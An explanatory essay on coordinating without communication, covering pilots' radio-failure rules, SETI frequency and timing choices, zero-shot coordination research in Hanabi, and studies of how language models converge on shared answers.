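Other orders of priority would also work. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, sets out a different one in its *Annex 2* (2024). A pilot whose radio fails in cloud, outside radar coverage, keeps to her last assigned speed and level, or to the minimum altitude if that is higher, for 20 minutes after she fails to report over a compulsory reporting point. She then changes to the speed and level in her flight plan. Where controllers use radar, the period is 7 minutes from the latest of three events: reaching the assigned level or minimum altitude, missing a compulsory report, or setting her transponder (which answers radar signals) to 7600, the code for radio failure.

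Under ICAO's procedure, the pilot in the example would therefore stay at 7,000 feet for a while, except where the terrain required 10,000, and then go to 11,000. She would never use the 9,000 feet she had been told to expect, whereas under the US rule she would never use the 11,000 feet in her flight plan. Either rule lets the controller plan around her flight path, but if she followed one and he relied on the other, she could be thousands of feet from the altitude he expected.

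ICAO's wording is more careful on one point than the American rule, which refers only to times and clearances that the pilot has received. Under ICAO's rule, she starts her descent at the expected approach time "last received and acknowledged". If her transmitter fails before her receiver does, she may hear a new time but be unable to confirm it, and the controller can't tell whether she heard it. Using only acknowledged times means that she starts her descent at a time she and the controller each know the other knows.

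### Where pilot and controller can still differ

The first edition of Annex 2, in 1948, gave a pilot without radio three options: fly in visual conditions, land as soon as practicable, or continue strictly according to the flight plan. Later editions added most of the detail. According to the *Communication Failure Policy Review* (2025) by the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), this detail mainly helps controllers, because it makes the aircraft's path easier to predict.

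One of the old choices remains in clear weather. ICAO tells the pilot to keep to visual conditions and land at the nearest suitable aerodrome, but also lets her complete the flight on instruments "if considered advisable". The controller doesn't know which she will choose. IFATCA warns that he may keep directing other aircraft away from a path she has left, and could even bring them closer to her. The United Kingdom has published that it expects instrument flights on its air routes to follow the procedure for cloud even in clear weather. This removes the doubt only when pilots know about it, and IFATCA says that busy crews may overlook such local variations. European authorities instead let a pilot set her transponder to 7601 to tell the controller that she will stay in visual conditions and land at the nearest suitable aerodrome.

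A definite rule can also depend on a fact that the two people see differently. According to an earlier IFATCA study, crews are unlikely to know whether controllers are watching them on radar. If a pilot wrongly thinks they aren't, she may keep her old level for 20 minutes when the controller expects her to change after 7. The pilot and controller may also notice the failure at different times. They don't talk continuously, and in a large area the controller may not discover for many minutes that she can't hear him. IFATCA therefore recommends that a pilot who notices a failure keep to her clearance for a minimum time before doing anything else, so that the controller can make room around her.

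The American text also has gaps. If the clearance limit isn't the start of an approach, the pilot has to go to "a fix from which an approach begins" (a fix is a defined position on the route). An airport may have several such fixes, and the rule doesn't specify which one to choose, or which airport to land at if she finds clear weather. The FAA admits that it is "virtually impossible" to write rules for every situation, and expects pilots to use good judgement where the regulation doesn't cover theirs. In an emergency they may depart from it. The controller then has to guess what the pilot will find sensible, as the man in the department store has to guess where his wife will go.

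Pilots would be better off with more options in some of these cases. Under ICAO's rule, a pilot whose radio fails soon after take-off on a long flight may have to continue in cloud for hours and cross several borders. Some states have sent military jets to intercept aircraft that had lost contact. ICAO is considering whether to let pilots return to the departure airport or divert to an alternate one named in the flight plan. IFATCA's paper supports more flexibility but expects controllers to leave more empty space around the aircraft until they know which option the pilot has taken.

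## Choosing a radio frequency for an unknown civilisation

Unlike a pilot without radio, who can count on the controller having read the same regulations, astronomers searching for signals from other civilisations have no shared rules to rely on. They don't know whether anybody is sending, and a sender would share no language, culture or history with them. To make contact, the two sides have to choose the same radio frequency independently. The sender also has to aim at Earth, and the signal has to arrive while a telescope here is pointing towards its source.

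People who work on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) often compare their problem with Schelling's meeting in New York. The television network ABC staged that meeting in 2006 with six pairs of people. According to Massive Science's *To find extraterrestrials, we have to think like extraterrestrials*, all of them chose noon, and within hours they had gathered at either Times Square or the top of the Empire State Building. In *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI*, the astronomer Jason Wright (2020) attributes their success to their shared knowledge of the city's landmarks and of noon as a special time. He adds that we can be sure of having very little in common with an alien species.

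### The case for hydrogen

Cocconi and Morrison, two physicists at Cornell University, made the first serious proposal in *Searching for Interstellar Communications* (1959). They began by ruling out frequencies that a planet's atmosphere may absorb, those below about 1 MHz (a million cycles per second) and above about 30,000 MHz. The wide radio band that remains includes what they called "a unique, objective standard of frequency", the line at 1420 MHz where neutral hydrogen gas emits radio waves.

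Hydrogen is the most common element in the universe, so Cocconi and Morrison expected any civilisation that takes up radio astronomy to build a sensitive receiver for the 21-centimetre hydrogen line early on. An older civilisation trying to reach newcomers would expect this too, and would transmit on the frequency they were already listening to. The argument therefore relies both on the line being conspicuous and on the listener being able to work out that the sender would choose it for the listener's convenience.

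Schelling took up the idea within months, but only in a footnote to *The Strategy of Conflict*, as another example of people trying to meet without communicating. He quotes the sentence about the unique standard. (Massive Science attributes these words to Schelling himself.) He also quotes the journalist John Lear, who wrote that any astronomer on Earth would name 1420 MHz at once. Astronomers on Earth have all read much the same textbooks, so their agreement is weak evidence that another civilisation would choose the same frequency.

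Listeners have to search a range around this frequency, because a signal's frequency shifts if its source is moving towards or away from us. Cocconi and Morrison allowed for about 300 kHz either way. A modern receiver with channels 2.7 Hz wide would have to check about 220,000 of them.

### The rival frequencies

All that hydrogen also makes the line noisy, which is one reason people have looked for alternatives. In 1971 Bernard Oliver and John Billingham proposed the quieter band between the hydrogen line and a hydroxyl line at 1667 MHz. Hydrogen and hydroxyl combine to make water, and in a passage quoted by David Darling, they compared the band to the water hole where different species have always met. Oliver's *The rationale for the water hole* also argues that a civilisation will use the cheapest method that works, which for interstellar radio means a frequency in the quiet region between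 1,000 and 10,000 MHz.

The argument from cost doesn't require the two sides to share any symbols, whereas the argument from water assumes that life elsewhere also depends on water. The water hole is also too wide to be a good meeting place, since it has room for about 90 million of those 2.7 Hz channels. Its upper edge is unclear because, as Supercluster notes, hydroxyl has four lines between 1,612 and 1,720 MHz. *On a cosmic alphabet* counts about ten other prominent hydrogen lines inside the band.

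Another idea is to multiply the frequency of the hydrogen line by π. Natural hydrogen doesn't emit at the resulting frequency, so a signal there would look deliberate, and anyone who knows the hydrogen line and π could work it out. *Searching for Extraterrestrial Intelligence with the Square Kilometre Array* (2014) gives this frequency as 4,462 MHz. But *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (2017), which describes a puzzle built around a pretend alien message, puts the message at 452 MHz, the result of multiplying the wavelength by π, which divides the frequency by π.

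Other proposals avoid the hydrogen line and use constants of physics. Sivaram (2017), in *Alternative Standard Frequencies for Interstellar Communication*, starts from the time light would take to go once round a hydrogen atom. One divided by this time gives a frequency in the X-ray range. Sivaram lowers it to 2,556.8 MHz by multiplying it four times by the fine-structure constant, a pure number of about 1/137 that measures the strength of the electromagnetic force.

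Wright begins with the physicist Max Planck, who in 1900 combined the speed of light, the constant of gravitation and his own constant into units that he thought would be meaningful even to "extraterrestrial and non-human cultures". One of them is the Planck time, t_P, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. The matching frequency is far too high to use, so Wright also multiplies by α, as many times as necessary:

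frequency = αⁿ / (2π t_P), for whole numbers n.

He calls the result a comb and each frequency a tooth. Tooth 13 is visible light, tooth 15 is at 26,158 MHz and tooth 16 is at 190.89 MHz. The comb has no tooth in Oliver's preferred region.

### How universal the constants are

Wright acknowledges that the frequencies in his comb depend on many choices that make no difference to the physics. Physicists usually work with ħ, which is Planck's constant h divided by 2π, while astronomers more often use h. One could multiply by e, the base of natural logarithms, instead of α. The value of α would itself change if it were defined using the smallest electric charge in nature, which belongs to the quark, instead of the electron's charge. Even the use of π is partly a matter of taste, because many formulas would be shorter with a single symbol for 2π.

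| Idea | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| The hydrogen line and π | Multiply the frequency: 4,462 MHz | Multiply the wavelength: 452 MHz |
| The hydrogen atom and powers of α | Start from light circling the atom: 2,557 MHz | Start from half the electron's rest energy: 1,278 MHz |
| Planck units and powers of e | Use ħ: 2,909 MHz | Use h, nearest tooth: 2,683 MHz |

The second row is the most informative. The first figure is Sivaram's and the second comes from one of Wright's alternative combs. Wright learned of Sivaram's work only after publishing his own, and found that one frequency was exactly twice the other. They weren't trying to match, but they had trained in the same physics and used the same ingredients, and their frequencies still differed by more than a thousand megahertz.

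Wright also observes that an astronomer and a theoretical physicist might disagree about what is obvious. The astronomer imagines a counterpart with a telescope who sees the same spectral lines, while the physicist imagines one who must understand the fundamental constants to build a transmitter. Variable frame theory describes this problem, in which players can use only the descriptions that occur to them, but here neither player knows anything about how the other thinks.

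### Choosing a direction and a time

A sender and receiver can use a planet's orbit to choose both a direction and a time. When the orbit is edge-on to us, the planet crosses in front of its star once per orbit and dims it slightly. If a sender on the planet always transmits directly away from the star, anyone in the signal's path will receive it just when they see the planet halfway across. The signal and the starlight travel together, so neither side needs to know how far away the other is. *A Green Bank Telescope search for narrowband technosignatures between 1.1-1.9 GHz* (2022) describes a search timed to 12 such transits.

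The same idea is harder to apply when Earth is the planet in transit. A distant civilisation in the plane of Earth's orbit could see Earth cross the Sun, and might time a signal to reach us at the middle of a crossing, when the sender is directly opposite the Sun in our sky. The sender would need to know the distance precisely to allow for the signal's travel time. *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (Gerrard and Sheikh, 2026) describes a search for such signals with the Allen Telescope Array in California. A pilot of about 24 hours found nothing of interest, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026). By September 2026 the main survey had covered about 12% of its 87,660 planned positions. From 169 million initial detections, the team had picked out 25 signals, at ten positions, that seemed to come from the right part of the sky, and it planned to observe all ten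 positions again.

This survey covers 2,356 to 3,700 MHz, so it would miss a sender who chose the right direction and time but transmitted on the hydrogen line, in the water hole or at π times the hydrogen frequency.

A supernova can serve as a signal to start. If a civilisation transmits as soon as it sees the explosion, the delay between our seeing the supernova and receiving the signal is

delay in years = d(1 − cos θ),

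where d is the sender's distance from us in light years and θ is the angle in our sky between the sender and the supernova, which must be much further away. Light from supernova 1987A reached Earth in 1987. A sender 30 light years away at a right angle to it would see it at about the same time as we did, and we would have received the signal in 2017. From a sender on the opposite side of the sky, it would arrive in 2047. As *Searching the SETI Ellipsoid with Gaia* (2022) explains, the stars whose signals are due at any given moment lie on an ellipsoid, with Earth and the supernova as its foci. Cabrales, Davenport and colleagues (2024), in *Searching the SN 1987A SETI Ellipsoid with TESS*, checked the brightness of 32 of these stars at the right time and found nothing unusual.

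The supernova method demands a lot of the sender, who has to broadcast in every direction. *Hybrid Strategy for Coordinated Interstellar Signaling* (2025) favours a scheme in which senders need to cover only a ring on the sky at any one time, and listeners don't need to know the senders' distances. *A Dual-Burst Geometrical Prescription for Concurrent Signaling* (2026) sets the timing by two bursts instead of one, but leaves open which two to use, and ten equally conspicuous bursts would give 45 possible pairs.

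Some civilisation also has to transmit, because if they all only listen, none will hear anything. *Mutual detectability* (2020) proposes that when civilisations on two planets can each see the other's planet in transit, the one with better evidence of the other should transmit. Both can work out which one that is from the sizes of the planets and the brightness of the stars. This assigns roles without an agreement, but it works only if both sides have thought of it.

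### The cost of another good idea

Suppose k frequencies stand out equally to both sides, and each side picks one at random. The two sides choose the same frequency with probability 1/k. With ten candidates the chance is 10%, and adding an equally good eleventh lowers it to 9.1%. If the sides must also choose among five equally good ways of setting the time, the chance of matching on both with ten frequencies is 1 in 50.

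That assumes they have the same list. If each side has ten candidates but only two appear on both lists, the chance of a match on frequency falls to 2/10 × 1/10, or 2%. When players can pick only one frequency, a new proposal helps if it stands out enough to replace the others for both of them. Wright doesn't claim that his comb stands out this much. He sees no strong argument that it is better than earlier proposals, and thinks there are probably many equally compelling frequencies nobody has suggested.

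He nevertheless thinks that adding to the list "can only help", and for a listener who can try everything on it, this is right. If the sender uses s of the k frequencies and the listener checks m of them, both chosen at random, the chance that they have at least one in common is

1 − C(k − s, m) / C(k, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. With 20 candidates, the chances are as follows:

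| | Listener checks 1 | Listener checks 5 | Listener checks 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender uses 1 | 5% | 25% | 100% |
| Sender uses 3 | 15% | 60% | 100% |

Wright recommends that senders use several frequencies for this reason, but dividing the power among them shortens the signal's range. A sender who splits the same power three ways can reach only 58% as far on each frequency, which covers about a fifth of the volume of space. When the listener checks five frequencies, a match becomes 2.4 times as likely, but only a fifth as many stars are within range. The shorter range would matter less to a sender aiming at one nearby star than to one hoping to reach as many civilisations as possible.

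In 1960 the astronomer Frank Drake had to tune through the channels one at a time, whereas the Breakthrough Listen project now searches billions at once. A listener with such a receiver doesn't have to choose between h and ħ if the frequencies they give are both within its range. Wright also suggests looking for combs with any spacing, so that the listener doesn't have to guess which constants the sender used.

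Special frequencies still have some use, because a search of billions of channels produces many false alarms. If noise triggers a false alarm in one channel in a million, a billion channels give a thousand. Breakthrough Listen therefore ignores anything weaker than 25 times the typical noise. Wright argues that someone checking only two or three special frequencies could detect signals several times fainter. This is somewhat optimistic for his own comb, because he estimates that motion and uncertainty about the constants blur each tooth by at least 7 parts per million. At 26,158 MHz, that means checking about 136,000 channels, which is still far fewer than a billion.

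Better equipment has made it less important to guess the frequency, but the listener still has to choose where and when to look, because a telescope will miss a signal that arrives while it is pointing elsewhere.

### What could stand out to both sides

The most plausible common ground is what both sides would encounter while trying to do the same thing. An essay on Centauri Dreams calls this "implicit coordination" and recommends keeping the signal simple and basing it on features of space that both sides can observe. Noise and absorption affect everyone who uses radio between the stars, so both sides can use them to narrow the choice to a region of the spectrum, though not to a single frequency, without any shared ideas about numbers or symbols.

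The hydrogen line can serve as a shared frequency, and a listener can find it in the sky without choosing any units. *Counting on Beauty* (2008) calls it the most "parsimonious" channel, provided that the concept of hydrogen is universal among intelligent species. That seems a safer assumption than a shared preference for ħ, the reduced Planck constant. The transit of a sender's planet may be even better for choosing when to signal, since anyone watching it is already looking towards the sender.

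Even if the physics is the same everywhere, what stands out depends on how advanced a civilisation's science is. Wright (2017), in *Exoplanets and SETI*, describes how the first discoveries of planets around other stars drew searches towards those stars. Later discoveries showed that at least a tenth of stars probably have a rocky planet at a suitable temperature, so neglecting stars without known planets no longer made sense. Human astronomers changed their minds about which stars stood out within a few decades, and a sender may be thousands of years ahead of them.

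Nobody can yet test any of these judgements the way Schelling could, by counting how many people said heads, because no search has found a confirmed signal. Astronomers may have looked in the wrong places, or nobody may be sending, in which case, as Wright says, focal points are irrelevant.

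## Hanabi: agents trained together and agents trained apart

To test coordination without prior contact, AI researchers train two game-playing programs, or agents, separately, then put them on the same team and see how well they score. Their main test has been Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players.

The players try to build five piles of cards, one in each colour, each running from 1 up to 5. In each colour, the deck has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards but their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint points out all the cards of one colour, or all the cards of one number, in a partner's hand. The team starts with eight hints and gets one back by discarding a card or playing a 5. It also starts with three lives and loses one whenever a player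 plays a card that doesn't fit on a pile. The score is the number of cards on the piles, up to 25, but it is usually zero if the team loses all its lives.

Suppose Alice tells Bob that his second card is green. Bob can't tell from the literal meaning of the hint whether to play the card. Alice could use another hint to give him the number, but the team doesn't have enough hints to give two for every card. If they both follow the convention of pointing out a colour only when the card is ready to play, one hint is enough. Many other conventions would also work, so Alice and Bob have to coordinate on what their hints mean.

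### How partners develop a private code

In reinforcement learning, a program plays a game many times, and training makes the choices that led to higher scores more likely. In self-play training, the agent's partner is a copy that learns along with it. Suppose that early on, the agent happens to hint blue slightly more often when its partner's first card is playable. Playing the first card after a blue hint then works slightly more often than usual, so training makes that response more common. This makes blue hints more useful, so training makes them more common too. Eventually "blue" means "play your first card". In another training run, the same might happen with red.

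Partners trained together have in effect made an agreement before the test. Lewis's telephone users in Oberlin could expect a stranger in the town to have had much the same experiences. But different chance events shaped an agent from another training run, and it could not learn from the rules of Hanabi what a blue hint means to this pair.

Researchers measure the problem by comparing an agent's scores in self-play, with the partner it trained with, and in cross-play, with a partner from a separate training run. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) did this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with 12 agents trained by a leading method of the time. They trained four slightly different network designs three times each, from different random starting points. The agents averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard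 your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

Those scores are out of date. Later methods have almost closed the gap in Hanabi, mainly by preventing agents from developing private codes.

### Nine equal levers and an odd one

Hu and colleagues explain their method with a simpler game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and both win 1 point if they pull the same one. They have no shared names for the levers, so they can only choose at random, and they win 1/10 of a point on average. Haller and Crawford also assumed that their players had no shared names for their options.

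Now suppose one lever is worth only 0.9 points. Partners who train together can still settle on any of the other nine and win a full point every time, so self-play training would never lead them to the lower-value lever. But strangers who choose at random among the nine match one time in nine, so they average about 0.11 points. If both pull the lower-value lever, they get 0.9.

The odd lever is the better choice because it is the only one of its kind. Its lower payoff hardly matters, since strangers would do better with it even if it paid 0.12. Schelling reasoned the same way about the map with many houses and one crossroads, but here the payoffs make one option stand out. The choice works only if both players reason this way, since a player who pulls the odd lever gets nothing if their partner pulls a different one. It also depends on the levers having no useful labels. If they stood in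 a row, two people might well both pull the first one and win the full point.

### Training with shuffled labels

Other-Play changes self-play so that training favours choices like the odd lever. It works as follows:

1. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, any of the nine equal levers can swap places, but the odd one has to stay where it is. In Hanabi, the five colours can swap places in 120 ways, but the numbers can't, because the piles have to run from 1 to 5.
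2. Before each training game, the program draws a random relabelling for each player. One player's red may now be the other's blue.
3. The agents play under these different labels, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely, as in ordinary self-play.

If π¹ and π² are the two players' strategies, φ is a relabelling and J is the average score, training looks for the strategies with the highest value of

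average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)).

In the lever game, always pulling the third lever is now worth only 0.11, because the relabelling may send the partner to any of the nine. Pulling the odd lever is still worth 0.9. In Hanabi, the rule "a blue hint means play your first card" breaks down because blue keeps its label only one time in five, though a rule about numbers can still work.

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play with and without an extra training task, in which the agent predicted whether each of its cards was playable.

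| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play greatly improved cross-play scores and barely lowered self-play scores. But the prediction task improved cross-play even more, so swapped colours can't have been the only problem. Some private codes still work however the colours are relabelled. One Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works just as well when red becomes blue.

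Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People scored an average of 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent, though in this test a team that did so kept its points. The trial was small, but the difference is large, and the Other-Play agent did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons in which both agents faced the same deck.

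Other-Play requires someone to know the symmetries in advance, and even a complete list may not be enough. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) used a different training method and found cross-play scores of 4.02 without Other-Play and 8.61 with all 120 colour relabellings. They then had each agent search for its own relabellings, meaning changes that turned one successful strategy into another equally successful one. Such a change might replace one signalling system with another, even if it didn't correspond to any symmetry in the rules. With 11 of these, the cross-play score rose to 21.64.

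Other-Play can also leave agents with a tie between equally good plans. Muglich and colleagues describe a game with three equal levers and two rounds, in which the players see each other's first choice. Other-Play leads to Haller and Crawford's rule for three places. Goyal and Janssen had pointed out that with only two levers, there are two equally good plans for what to do after a match. Separate training runs may therefore produce different plans.

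Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that Other-Play is not optimal for this reason, but becomes optimal with a tie-breaking rule. They didn't regard this as a real solution, because designers who agree on an arbitrary way to break ties are relying on the kind of arbitrary choice they had set out to avoid.

### Taking hints literally

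A year after Other-Play, some of the same researchers proposed *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), a method that doesn't need a list of symmetries. It trains agents to interpret their partner's past actions as if they were random, but to expect sensible play from then on. A random player's hint that a card is green is still true, but it gives no reason to think the card is playable, so the agent uses only the literal content of hints.

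They illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess wins the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal to Bob by turning a light on or leaving it off, which doesn't affect the score. She can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal, or end the game and take 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and take half a point.

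Partners who train together learn to use the light and always win 10. But "on" means "cat" in about half of the training runs and "dog" in the others, so partners trained in separate runs win 10 about half the time and lose 10 the rest, averaging about zero.

Off-belief learning leads Alice to remove the barrier. If Bob treats the light as random, he thinks a cat and a dog equally likely. A guess would then score 0 on average, so he takes the half point. Alice can therefore expect 0.5 points from using the light, 1 from ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier. Agents from separate training runs can all get those 5 points.

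The distinction between past and future actions is essential here. A level-1 player in level-k theory would expect Bob to keep choosing at random even after seeing the animal, so she would end the game and take 1 point rather than give up points to show it to him.

Designers can repeat the procedure to add further levels. A level-2 agent interprets its partner's past actions as those of a level-1 agent, which gives useful hints, so it can infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. Conventions return, but each one develops from the level below instead of from an accident in training. The last column of the table shows scores with a program trained on records of online games to imitate human players.

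| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level-1 result gives a rough idea of how much conventions add to a Hanabi score. Agents that use almost no conventions score about 21, and the best self-play agents score about 24. The 2020 agents gained about three points from their private codes with their own partners and lost about 18 with strangers.

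Off-belief learning works well when one player acts and another sees the result and must decide what it means. It does not help when players act simultaneously and only once, because there are no past actions to interpret. Hu and colleagues suggest treating such a game as if the players moved in turn without seeing each other's moves. In the game with ten levers, this leads a player to avoid the only lever that strangers could reliably both choose. If she thinks the other player has pulled a lever at random, she expects 0.1 from any of the nine equal levers and 0.09 from the odd one.

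The agents also can't learn a partner's habits during a game. Two people who start Hanabi without any conventions may notice after a few turns that colour hints have always meant "play", and start to rely on it. An agent that treats its partner's past actions as random would ignore the pattern.

### Where cross-play scores now stand

The highest cross-play scores come from a change to a standard training method, which rewards agents for keeping some randomness in their choices during training. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) made this reward at least five times larger than usual. After training, they had the agents always take the action to which their learned policy assigned the highest probability.

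The bonus pulls the agent back towards treating blue and red alike. A slight preference for blue adds almost no reward at first, so a large bonus removes it before a code can develop around it. Preferences that the rules of the game support can survive. Forkel and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same strategy, which respects all the symmetries of the game.

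| Players | Small bonus: self-play | Small bonus: cross-play | Large bonus: self-play | Large bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With a different network design, cross-play scores reached 24.46 for two players and 23.59 for five. The previous best for two players was 24.30. Some deals make a perfect score impossible, so two-player scores have little room to improve.

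A large bonus doesn't work in every game. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the bonus needed to make separate training runs agree is so large that the agents hardly learn to play. The game with the cat and the dog shows why this can happen. If Alice loses 8 points instead of 5 for removing the barrier, she can still end up with 10 − 8 = 2 points, more than the 1 point for ending the game. But with enough randomness to prevent private codes, Bob makes too many mistakes during training for Alice to learn to remove the barrier.

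These cross-play scores are all for agents trained by the same method, and mostly with the same code. Two companies working from the same written description might write different programs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters by varying details of an Other-Play program for Yokai, such as the number of network layers. They kept 11 versions that played well enough in self-play. Agents scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the details made no clear difference. This is encouraging, but one team chose all the variations, and independent teams might differ in ways it didn't think of.

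Agents trained by different methods have much more trouble coordinating. In the 2021 tests, the level-4 agents averaged 23.76 with one another but only 14.46 with an Other-Play agent that communicated mainly through numbers. High cross-play scores among agents trained by the same method therefore show that the method gives consistent results, but not that its agents can play well with any partner.

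### Language models as partners

Two language models have much more in common than two agents that know only Hanabi. Both have learned from a great deal of human writing, so they can use the names of things as people do and can play a game without training on it first. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes a text version of Hanabi that a language model can play after further training on expert games.

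In an early study, *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested language models on four cooperative games and found that the models coped well with new partners, unlike agents trained by reinforcement learning. The models did best when the right move depended mainly on the visible state of the game, and had more difficulty when they needed to consider what a partner believed or intended.

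Hanabi requires this second kind of reasoning. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, had language models play a smaller version of the game and found that most failures came from different assumptions about conventions. In a common failure, the model receiving a hint followed the "Good Touch Principle", under which players hint only at cards that the team will play, but the model giving the hint had not. Scores in the smaller game aren't comparable with the specialised agents' 24.46, but the models made the same kind of mistake as the self-play agents of 2020.

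The mistake is easier to see in the cat and dog game. Hayler and colleagues told the models that they would play with unfamiliar partners and should aim for high scores with them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro still used the light to mean "cat", after noting in its reasoning that neither meaning had an inherent advantage. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, wrote that the natural convention was for the light to mean "dog". On average, pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed by removing the barrier. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose this safe option. Results with newer models were mixed. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose it more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

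Performance got worse when Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical copy, though this might be expected to help, since both copies should find the same convention natural. The rate at which GPT-5.2 removed the barrier fell from about 75% to about 5%. It turned the light on instead, regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Knowing that its partner was the same model may have made it more confident that a convention existed, but it didn't give the two copies one they could use.

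Names can still help language models coordinate where they can't help agents trained without them. In one small game, the models wrote programs that had to pair the letters A and C with the numbers 1 and 2. Separately written programs nearly always paired A with 1 and C with 2. Agents trained with Other-Play or off-belief learning ignore such labels and would choose a safer option with a lower reward.

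The same habit causes trouble when the labels suggest more than one answer. Some of the programs for the cat and dog game put the animals in alphabetical order and paired "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, and paired "cat" with "off". In German the alphabetical order is reversed, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*. In a new version of the lever game, one lever paid slightly more than the others and another had a big red arrow next to it. Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the lever with the higher payoff, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Either rule would have worked if both players had used it, as with the famous and the odd names in San Diego.

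Hayler and colleagues suggest that developers agree on a short set of written principles and give them to their models in advance. Their own set tells a model to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention or division of roles. Like the aviation rules for radio failure, it can cover situations that nobody discussed individually. With these instructions, models consistently removed the barrier, and GPT-5.2 failed less often in five of the nine games tested. But in games where the players could have established a convention during play, the models kept choosing the safe option and never did so.

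## One-word answers from 105 language models, compared with people

In the cat and dog game, one language model treated "cat" as the natural meaning of the light, and another treated "dog" as the natural meaning. On more familiar questions, models from different developers often give the same answer without being asked to agree. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models from more than twenty developers, asking for a one-word answer to each. For "Name a tree", 95% of the answers were "oak".

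Each model received each request eight times, each time in a new conversation that didn't mention other models or matching. The models were therefore in the same position as the pickers in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their answers show which defaults they share, but not whether they can coordinate.

Parikh counted two answers as matching only if they were the same word, ignoring capitals, plurals and variant spellings. The last column of the table gives the coordination index for the whole pool, calculated from the shares.

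| Request | Commonest answer | Its share of all answers | Chance that two random answers match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A desert | Sahara | 99% | At least 98% |
| A tree | Oak | 95% | At least 90% |
| A flower | Rose | 92% | At least 85% |
| Any word | Serendipity | 46% | 21–22% |
| A gemstone | Diamond | 30% | About 23% |
| A virtue | Honesty | 23% | At least 5% |

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the replies, and in the median category the most common answer made up 58%. When asked for any word at all, the models answered "serendipity" in 372 of 816 replies. The next most common answer, "apple", came up 44 times. Because the rest were scattered over 121 other words, two answers drawn at random would match only a little more than one time in five.

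Requiring a one-word answer might have pushed the models towards obvious choices. When Parikh dropped this requirement and took the first answer in each longer reply, oak still led with 95%, but the most common painter changed from Picasso, named 59% of the time under the one-word limit, to Vincent van Gogh, perhaps because his name doesn't fit as neatly into one word.

### Scoring how conventional a model is

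Parikh also gave each model a score, called answer-choice surprisal, for how unusual its answers were. An answer's score depends on how often the *other* models gave it:

surprisal = −log₂[(times other models gave this answer + 1) / (all answers from other models + number of different answers)].

The fraction estimates how likely the other models are to give the answer. Without the "plus one", an answer that no other model gave would have a probability of zero and an infinite score. Surprisal is measured in bits, and each extra bit means the answer is half as likely.

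Suppose that, when asked for any word, a model said "serendipity" seven times and "lantern" once. The other models gave 816 − 8 = 808 answers, and there were 122 different words in all, so the denominator is 808 + 122 = 930. The other models said "serendipity" 365 times, which gives (365 + 1)/930, or 39%, and a surprisal of 1.35 bits. They said "lantern" 23 times, which gives (23 + 1)/930, or 2.6%, and a surprisal of 5.28 bits. The model's average for this request is (7 × 1.35 + 5.28)/8 = 1.84 bits. A word that no other model gave would have a surprisal of 9.86 bits.

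Averaged over the categories, scores ran from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Nearly a third of Phi-4's answers came from no other model. A high score can mean that a model has unusual preferences, as when Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese all eight times, or that its answers vary a lot. WizardLM-2 scored 3.04 in the main test but only 0.94, below every other model, when Parikh turned down the randomness in its answers, because its first choice was usually the same as the other models'.

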